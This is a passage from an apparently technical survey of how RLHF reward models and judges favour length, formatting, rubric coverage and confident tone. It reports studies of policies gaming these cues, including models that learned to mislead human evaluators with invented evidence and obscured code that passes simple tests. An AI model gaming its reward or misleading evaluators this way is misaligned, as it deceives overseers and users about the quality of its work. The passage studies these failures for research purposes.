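Bu and colleagues' results allow a rough check on labelled pairs. Their ordinary reward model, also trained on WebGPT, chose wrongly in 19% of the pairs they call length-sensitive and 64% of those they call length-neutral. They sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by the wording of the question. If "length-sensitive" means that the preferred answer was longer, the model picked the longer answer in 81% of those pairs and 64% of the others. Taking WebGPT's 55.7% as the first group's share gives about 73% overall, close to the 76% in the table.

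The same sorting makes these error rates weak evidence that there are two kinds of question. A rater who picks the shorter answer by accident also puts that pair in the length-neutral group, whatever the question was. The comparison between forums is better evidence that the validity of length as a cue varies with the prompt.

### Why a reward model learns length

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found a similar dependence on length in 4,000 answers scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The paper treats length as a confounder, which may correlate with the preferred answer because the two share a cause or because annotators tend to favour longer text.

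Singhal and colleagues examined training to find where the dependence on length comes from. They trained each reward model for five passes over its data. For every pair, they measured the model's confidence as the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other, averaged over all passes except the first. Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, so the model learned little from them. They then grouped the pairs by confidence and computed how often the preferred answer was the longer one in each group.

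The share rose steadily with the model's confidence. The preferred answer was usually the longer one when the model was confidently right and the shorter one when it was confidently wrong. Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small set of "easy" pairs, in which the longer answer is preferred, may dominate training because the model can't learn a clear pattern from the rest.

This account is plausible, but the pattern doesn't establish it. Any model whose scores follow length, for whatever reason, will be confidently right when the longer answer is preferred and confidently wrong when the shorter one is. Changing the training data is a better test, and Singhal and colleagues tried three changes:

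- They balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length difference.
- They kept only about half of the pairs, chosen by the model's confidence.
- They added pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question beats a good answer to some other question. This teaches the model to check relevance, which length can't reveal.

Each cell gives the model's accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by the correlation between score and length:

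| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced for length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Selected by confidence | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| With mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the dependence on length in WebGPT, but the resulting model was only 52.6% accurate, worse than always picking the longer answer. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable because length was still a valid cue in the held-out pairs, but accuracy that low means the model had learned almost nothing else. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed even though length no longer predicted the label on average, which supports the claim that data imbalance is not the whole explanation.

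Adding mismatched answers worked best. It lowered the correlation on every dataset without reducing accuracy, perhaps because it gave the model something else easy to learn. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than one with 7 billion.

### What reinforcement learning gained from length

Singhal and colleagues then trained policies against the reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. As on WebGPT, the average answer grew longer on Stack (from 203 to 257 tokens) and on RLCD (from 59 to 94).

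To separate the effect of length from other changes, they sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each bin. These averages rise if training improves answers of a given length. If training only makes answers longer, the answers move to higher-scoring bins and the averages within bins stay the same.

On WebGPT, only 0.02 points of the 0.82-point total gain, or 2%, came from within the bins. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit before training.

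The figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before training were as long as those written afterwards. It also counts longer answers with more relevant facts as a gain from length, so it doesn't mean that 98% of the improvement was padding. One published sample shows both a real improvement and padding. Asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate, the starting model wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups, while the trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails. The trained model then added several sentences, including a false claim that the magnetic force between the two metals makes them separate.

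In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one that considers only length:

$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens, with $L$ set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As a simpler comparison, they also had the starting model write eight answers and kept the longest. Simulated raters then compared each policy's answers to 500 prompts with those of the starting model. Each cell gives the average length in tokens, followed by how often the raters preferred the policy's answer:

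| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 50% | 203, 50% | 59, 50% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |
| PPO with the learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length-only reward without a KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |

On all three datasets, the length-only reward did about as well as the reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. The differences of one or two points are within chance for 500 prompts.

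But length alone doesn't explain the raters' preferences. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples was longer than the length-only policy's answers but only about as good as the starting model's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the length-only policy did better because of the KL penalty. Repetition and other meaningless filler are improbable under the starting model, so the penalty discourages them and the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. The results without a penalty fit this explanation well on RLCD, where the share fell from 64% to 51%, but not on Stack, where it hardly changed.

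### Whether the raters share the bias

These preferences come from AlpacaFarm, which uses OpenAI's language models to imitate a panel of 12 human annotators. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may themselves favour longer answers. If so, the length-only policy might have won because it exploited a bias toward length that the evaluators had in common with the learned reward.

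Several results show that the annotators did not judge answers by length alone. On RLCD, keeping the longest of eight samples nearly doubled the length of the answers, and training on length without a KL penalty almost tripled it, but neither method clearly beat the starting model. On Stack, the policy trained against the length-balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens per answer, compared with 203 for the starting model and 257 for the standard policy. The annotators still preferred the length-balanced policy to the standard one in 57% of comparisons.

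On WebGPT, most of the added length had no measurable effect on preference. A policy trained on rescaled rewards averaged 128 tokens, and one trained with the mismatched answers averaged 139. Annotators preferred each to the standard 230-token policy in 49% of comparisons, a tie. The learned reward thus kept increasing with length well past the point where annotators preferred longer answers.

This doesn't rule out a subtler bias, because the annotators could ignore repetition and still favour elaborate, fluent text whether or not it is accurate. Nobody checked the facts in the answers or asked human raters to compare the policies. The experiments therefore show that the learned reward was no better than a length target at producing answers these annotators preferred, but not how much either one improved the answers.

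### What the KL penalty changed

Singhal and colleagues also tripled the penalty $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.12. On WebGPT, this kept answers to 120 tokens and cut the reward gain from 0.82 to 0.20 points. The gain within bins was still tiny, at 0.03 instead of 0.02. The stronger penalty removed most of the gain from length, and other improvements did not replace it.

On Stack and RLCD, the tighter KL penalty barely affected length: answers averaged 250 and 97 tokens respectively, compared with 257 and 94 under the standard penalty. The annotators preferred the standard policy on all three datasets, choosing the more tightly constrained one in 43% to 45% of comparisons. This fits the earlier point that a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction.

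Other changes to PPO were unreliable. Excluding long answers from the updates kept length down on WebGPT, but on the other two datasets the reward no longer rose during training. An explicit length penalty worked only on RLCD. Even when training succeeded, every change to PPO still left answers longer than the starting model's. Answers became shorter than the starting model's only on Stack, and only after changes to the reward model's training data.

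Bu and colleagues later obtained a better trade-off with their adaptive reward model. Its policy wrote 228 tokens on average, against 261 for the ordinary reward model's policy and 198 for the starting model. GPT-4o judged the adaptive policy better in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary one better in 28%, with ties in the rest. The policies from the two reward models that suppress length everywhere lost more comparisons than they won. Any bias GPT-4o has toward long answers would have favoured the ordinary policy, which wrote the longest ones.

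### Length without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without first training a reward model. It starts from the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective given earlier. Solving that for the reward gives, up to a constant for each prompt,

$$\hat R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The policy thus contains an implicit reward, and DPO adjusts the policy's weights until this reward fits the preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. Because DPO learns from the same pairs, it can learn the same shortcut. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, DPO lengthened answers from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

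In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied how this depends on model size and distance from the reference policy. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference, their win rate generally rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, they often performed best after only a quarter of the training data. For DPO, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs was of little or no use for predicting the quality of the policy's summaries.

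To measure dependence on length, Rafailov and colleagues had each policy write summaries of new posts, then fitted a straight line predicting the log-ratio in the formula above from the number of tokens. The line fit much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and for every size it fit better when the policy had stayed near the reference. They propose that a model relies more on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or is kept near the reference.

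The log-ratio in their measure is a sum over tokens, so it can grow with length even if the policy has no preference for longer text. This makes the absolute level of the fit hard to interpret, but it doesn't obviously explain why the fit is closer for smaller models.

Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but this did not solve the problem. The penalty raised the model's length-adjusted win rate, but quality still rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference, and the penalty may have made this worse. The version without the penalty did better when the policy stayed close to the reference. Length is therefore only one of the features that such training can exploit.

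### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 and 2024 experiments used models that are now old and small, and developers have since paid far more attention to length. Some curate the preference data so that longer answers have no advantage, while others adjust the scores afterwards, as in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024). *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) still says that reward models often favour longer responses. That remains true of models trained on older data without a correction. For example, the scores from Bu and colleagues' ordinary WebGPT model had a rank correlation of 0.51 with length.

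The best open reward models are different. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent ones, three from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI, alongside an older model based on DeBERTa. A Llama model solved school mathematics problems, and they kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words) to each. The same Llama model then rewrote the correct solution much more verbosely, averaging 477 words. The rewrite was meant to keep the same final answer, so a judge of correctness should prefer both correct versions to the incorrect one equally often.

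The table also includes each model's rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of varied prompts and answers:

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Prefers concise correct to incorrect | Prefers verbose correct to incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
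| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually picked the correct one when that was much longer. The four newer models made the opposite error. They recognized concise correct solutions fairly well, but their accuracy fell by 7 to 25 percentage points when the correct solutions were verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection in the training data. An evaluator can reasonably mark down a correct solution for padding, but it should not rank that solution below a wrong one unless the rewriting introduced mistakes.

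The newer models' scores still correlate positively with length on RewardBench 2. This need not contradict the previous result, because that correlation pools answers to different prompts, and length in ordinary answers can carry information that deliberate padding doesn't. Fein and colleagues also compared 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts. Within a prompt, the average absolute correlation between score and length was only 0.10 across the five reward models. By the same conversion as before, a model with that correlation would favour one direction, longer or shorter, in about 53% of pairs, compared with 69% to 76% for the models of 2023. The comparison is rough because the prompts and policies differ, but the decline is large.

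A weak correlation in ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that length will stay the same during training. Li and colleagues also used a recent reward model, and Qwen3-8B's answers still doubled in length. If a reward model is overcorrected for length, a policy could instead learn to leave out steps that the reader needs.

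## Structure, checklist coverage and expressed confidence

Developers have spent years correcting judges for length, but other surface cues also raise scores, including lists and bold text, coverage of checklist points, and confident wording. Each can accompany quality in ordinary outputs, but a model can also produce each without the quality, some much more easily than others.

### Lists, bold text and tone

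Structure can help readers directly, since numbered steps are easier to follow than the same steps in a paragraph, and headings let readers skip what they don't need. It can also reflect knowledge, because a writer who understands a subject can divide it into sensible parts. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared preferred and rejected answers in several datasets. Both human raters and GPT-4 tended to prefer answers with lists, bold text, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger and, unlike the human raters, it also favoured emojis and links.

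The preferred answers may have had better content as well as more formatting. To isolate the format, Zhang and colleagues took 200 pairs of responses for each pattern, identical except that one version had the pattern and the other did not. The table shows how often (in percent) each judge preferred the version with the pattern, with ties counted as half:

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative tone |
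|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |

These judges all favor bold text, but their preferences differ on much of the other formatting. Emojis help a response with GPT-4 Turbo but hurt it with FsfairX. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several other biases, and that training strengthened its preference for lists.

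Zhang and colleagues treat any departure from 50% as bias, which is strict, since a recipe may really be worse without its numbered steps. The percentages also don't show how much weight a judge gives to format. A judge that used bold text only to break ties would prefer the bold version in 100% of these pairs, but would never choose worse content because of it. Some judges do more than break ties. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which bold text led GPT-4 to prefer inferior content. When Wu and Aji gave raters deliberately flawed answers in *Style Over Substance*, the raters scored those with factual errors higher than those that were too short or ungrammatical. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that language-model judges put style ahead of factual accuracy.

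Even a pure tie-breaker matters in training, because GRPO magnifies small score differences among equally correct answers.

A reward model can learn to prefer formatted answers from very little data. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 preference pairs and removed every sample that contained the pattern under study. A reward model trained on the rest preferred the version with a list in 51% of matched pairs. When they added about 100 pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list, the figure rose to 71.5%. About 500 such pairs raised it to 77.5%, and 500 pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The filtered data held no other evidence about lists, which makes the effect less surprising. In an ordinary dataset, many other pairs could contradict the added ones.

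Optimization then amplified the preference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used a lot of bold text and lists, and it used more after DPO, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither. Online training, in which the policy keeps generating new answers for the reward model to label, had a stronger effect. One round of online DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much extra formatting as offline DPO on 60,000 prompts, and later rounds added more.

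Deleting all preference pairs with formatted answers is a poor remedy. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, they lost 57% of their data, and the reward model became less accurate in all four categories of a standard benchmark. They had more success with a reward model that has two outputs. One output absorbs the effect of formatting during training, and developers can then discard that output. This reduced the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53% and for bold from 89% to 50.5%, with little or no loss of accuracy.

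### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, with one strength $\beta$ per chatbot. In August 2024, the organization behind the site added style to the formula, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

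Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each $z_k$ is the normalized difference between the two answers on one style feature, divided by their sum, so that 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer than in a long one. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients $\gamma_k$ together:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
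|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalization puts each difference in standard deviations, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes between equally strong models, and an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins 50.8%. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, mainly because answers with lists tend to be longer. This is consistent with the results from matched pairs, because the judges there had almost nothing but format on which to base their choice.

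Controlling for style changed the order of the models considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The adjusted ranking is an imperfect measure of substance. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that a worked explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. The regression would then attribute some real quality to style and subtract it. Readers may also value tone and readability for their own sake. In a draft paper on votes from the same site, the economist Caoui separates these from the models' intelligence and estimates that improvements in intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain and 71% for coding.

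A prominent case of a developer tuning a model for these voters is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, announced in April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) cited a score of 1417 on the leaderboard, by then called LMArena, for an "experimental chat version" of the model, but Meta released a different version for download. Willison (2025) reproduces LMArena's response, in which LMArena called the tested version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and faulted Meta for not making this clear. LMArena also changed its policies. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

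LMArena published more than 2,000 votes involving the experimental version. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena added the standard version a few days later, and it ranked 32nd.

In the same month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the regression to emojis and tone, and the experimental Maverick dropped in rank. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. Emojis had a coefficient near zero (−0.004), so they probably didn't help Maverick by themselves. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. Style therefore explains part of Maverick's high score. It may not explain the whole gap between the two versions, because they could have differed in other ways, and neither company's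 statement describes how Meta tuned the experimental one.

### Rubrics and the incentive to add material

A rubric divides quality into criteria that a judge can check one at a time. A medical rubric might require an answer to list at least three symptoms, to state a particular fact about blood volume, and to contain no incorrect statements. A language model, here called the verifier, decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

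$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise.

Coverage is a better cue than formatting because it depends on what the answer says. Medical advice is worse if it omits a dangerous drug interaction, and physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. But most criteria require the answer to include something. An extra sentence can satisfy another of these criteria and will rarely undo one already met, so adding material almost never lowers this part of the score.

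*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria, which penalize errors and other undesirable content, carried 8.6%. On HealthBench, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

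The few absence criteria can also penalize only a few errors. Criteria that require the judge to check correctness made up 3.6% of the weight, or roughly one criterion in a typical rubric of 26. If that criterion forbids any incorrect statement, only the first error lowers the score. The model that Mahmoud and colleagues later trained met only 36% of this weight at the start, so on many prompts it had already lost the credit and could make further errors without lowering its score.

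Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then checked the verdicts. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly credited to the policy that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

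HealthBench scores are consistent with this. The medical policy trained against GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, while the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a compound criterion, only implied the required statement, or mentioned a related idea instead of the required one. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker verifier, made about seven times as many mistakes.

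A better verifier does not fix a rubric that leaves out important faults. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

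The instructions for judging without the rubric may have contributed to this reversal, because they told the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The judges were therefore not neutral about the trade-off that training had made. Still, all three reached the same verdict, and conciseness fell by almost three points, which is more than the wording alone can explain.

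Mahmoud and colleagues also counted factual claims in answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria had more claims (correlation 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01), so the policy made more errors mostly because it made more claims. Pooling the prompts hid the link between meeting more criteria and making more errors, because hard prompts have both lower rubric scores and more errors.

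The gains by type of criterion suggest that the policy improved most where improvement was easiest:

| Type of criterion | Met before training | Met after training | Share of the shortfall closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 25.6% | 60.4% | 47% |
| Mentions a topic | 35.0% | 58.4% | 36% |
| Lists required items | 28.0% | 46.1% | 25% |
| States a specific fact | 21.1% | 33.7% | 16% |
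| Has the required style | 54.2% | 59.9% | 12% |
| Contains no errors | 36.2% | 39.1% | 5% |
| Respects a prohibition | 59.4% | 53.0% | none |

A stock disclaimer fits almost any medical answer, but a model must have learned a specific fact to include it. Style criteria are the exception, perhaps because some of them require plain language, which is harder to maintain when an answer includes extra material.

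Several newer papers propose changes to the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, meeting some criteria can make up for missing others. If a critical criterion has a weight of 5 and five easy ones have a weight of 1 each, an answer can miss the critical one and still earn half the reward. If a group of criteria earns credit only when all of them are met, an answer can no longer make up for missing one by meeting the others in the group.

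*Eat Your Precision* (2026) has the judge raise the weights of absence criteria, so that violating one lowers the score by at least as much as meeting more presence criteria could raise it. Mahmoud and colleagues' figures suggest that the increase would have to be large. Training raised the share of presence criteria met by 14.9 points and lowered the share of absence criteria met by only 2.0 points. The policy's score would have risen even with equal weights, and absence criteria would have needed about 88% of the total weight to cancel the gain. Criteria that capture so little of the damage need to be rewritten as well as given more weight.

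*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking by how far the training judge's scores exceed those of a stronger judge from another model family. This measure detects a lenient verifier but largely misses a bad rubric, because both judges check the same criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They give the policy the rubric in its instructions, have it write answers, and calculate how much less likely those answers are when the policy sees only the question. This gap narrowed as the panel's scores improved, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped narrowing around when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. Since the gap measures how closely the policy approaches the rubric, it can't reveal a fault in the rubric either.

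### Confident wording

Confidence is often informative because people usually have some idea of how much they know. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017), the psychologists John Wixted and Gary Wells reviewed research on police line-ups and concluded that a witness's confidence at the first identification is a strong indicator of accuracy if the police follow good procedures. Confidence is much less reliable later, because hearing that they picked the suspect makes witnesses more confident without improving their memory.

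Language models show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to its answers on a multiple-choice test with how often those answers were right. Before post-training, the average gap was 0.007, so answers with a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. After post-training, the gap was 0.074. Readers don't see these internal probabilities. They see wording such as "definitely" or "I think", which can fail to reflect a model's internal estimates even when those estimates are good.

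Judges tend to reward certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the human annotators behind preference data used for post-training were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Some of that preference may be reasonable, because hedging makes a correct answer less useful. It becomes a problem when annotators can't tell whether an answer is right and reward a confident tone either way.

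In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues tested whether reward models inherit a preference for confident answers. They added high or low confidence scores to otherwise unchanged answers and had reward models rate the results. The reward models tended to favour high stated confidence whether the answer was good or bad. Language models also stated higher confidence after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) than before it.

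Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One trains the reward model on extra pairs that rank a good answer higher when it states high confidence and a bad answer higher when it states low confidence. The other adjusts the reward during training according to whether the stated confidence fits the quality of the answer. Both corrections reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, while keeping performance close to that of ordinary training.

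A short calculation shows what such a correction has to achieve. Let $c$ be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and $p$ the probability that the answer is right. A judge that adds $kc$ to every score, for some positive $k$, makes it best to state $c=1$ always. Suppose that the judge instead adds $kc$ when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. The expected bonus is then

$$k\,p\,c-k\,(1-p)\,c=k\,(2p-1)\,c$$

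and $c=1$ is still best whenever $p$ exceeds one half. A model with a 55% chance of being right would claim certainty. A squared penalty avoids this. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-(c-y)^2\big]=-(c-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

which is highest at exactly $c=p$. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a penalty of this kind to a reward for correct answers in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and it improved calibration without a loss of accuracy. But the penalty requires a reliable value for $y$, which a judge that relies on confidence doesn't have.

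In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training for approval affects human judges. Evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage (from the QuALITY dataset) or solved a programming problem (from APPS). The researchers compared these verdicts with the known answers. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS.

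Changes of this size can make approval almost worthless as evidence. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and evaluators accept 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. An accepted answer then has a 64% chance of being correct. If evaluators instead accept 64% of the wrong ones, the chance drops to 52%.

Besides a confident tone, the models had learned to support their answers to the reading questions with selected or invented evidence and consistent arguments that contained subtle flaws. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tried. The models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. Expressed confidence can also increase when developers target something else, as Lamparth and colleagues found when they penalized length.

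Newer work tests whether models acting as judges use better evidence of reliability than tone. For *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 scenarios and gave them to 13 models. In one test, two sources contradict each other, and the model learns how often each has been right. The researchers then swap the track records and measure how far the model's choices shift. A model that always followed the more reliable source would shift by 100 percentage points.

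| Model | Identifies the more reliable source | Shift after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

All six models could name the better source, but some ignored it when they made their choice and relied more on other cues. GPT-5.4's choices depended heavily on whether several reports came from independent evidence (70 points). The older Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by 44 points when only the order of presentation changed. In Brunswik's terms, a judge can detect a cue perfectly and still show almost no utilization of it.

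Developers commonly check a judge by asking it about its standards, such as whether a confident tone proves anything. The model will probably give a sensible answer, but that doesn't show that it discounts tone in its verdicts. Instructions can change how models weigh evidence, at least in some cases. Telling two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models how to weigh the evidence raised their sensitivity to track records by 39 and 47 points compared with giving them a structured record of the same evidence. The scenarios did not vary how confident each source sounded, so they don't show how the models would weigh tone against a track record.

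### What it takes to produce each cue

The KL penalty gives a common scale for comparing the cues. If a share $p$ of the reference policy's responses have some feature, a policy that produces only those responses incurs a penalty of $\beta\log(1/p)$, so training has a reason to adopt the feature if the judge pays more than that for it. With $\beta=0.04$ and hypothetical but plausible frequencies:

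| Feature | Frequency before training | Divergence | Penalty in reward points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedging | 1 in 2 | 0.7 nats | 0.03 |
| Bulleted list or stock disclaimer | 1 in 4 | 1.4 nats | 0.06 |
| Fact the model knows but seldom mentions | 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 0.18 |
| Fact the model has not learned | 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 nats | 0.46 |

Confident wording is the easiest of these cues to produce because the model only has to leave out hedges. This takes no extra knowledge or length, and nothing in the finished answer shows that a hedge is missing. Formatting is almost as easy to add, but it is visible, so developers can count lists and bold words and correct for them, as LMSYS did. A clear layout also still gives readers some benefit when every answer has one, whereas if every answer sounds certain, readers lose a warning that might have made them check.

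Some checklist items are very easy for a model to cover, and others are practically impossible. Adding a disclaimer or a passing mention is easy, but training may never elicit a fact the model hasn't learned, so the last row of the table is optimistic. Rewarding coverage can therefore improve answers by drawing out facts that the model knows but tends to omit. However, the judge has to check that the added statements are true, because a plausible false statement may be as easy to produce as a disclaimer.

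## How fast and how far judges are fooled as optimization increases

The number of nats a policy must move to adopt a feature shows whether it is likely to do so, but not how far the policy can be optimized against a judge before a rising score stops meaning better answers. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 with their synthetic gold model. They used proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters and recorded the gold score as each policy moved away from its starting point.

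### The two overoptimization curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that one formula fits the gold score under best-of-n selection and another fits it under reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly overoptimization later reduces it. Both depend on the optimization method and the proxy.

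The formulas also imply how long the decline takes. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d=\alpha/\beta$, twice the distance and four times the divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at $e\approx2.7$ times the peak distance. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run whose gold score peaks at step 100 would therefore lose its entire gain by about step 270. Best-of-n takes far longer because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. If the gold score peaked at 150 samples, it would return to its starting value only at about 26 million, according to the formula.

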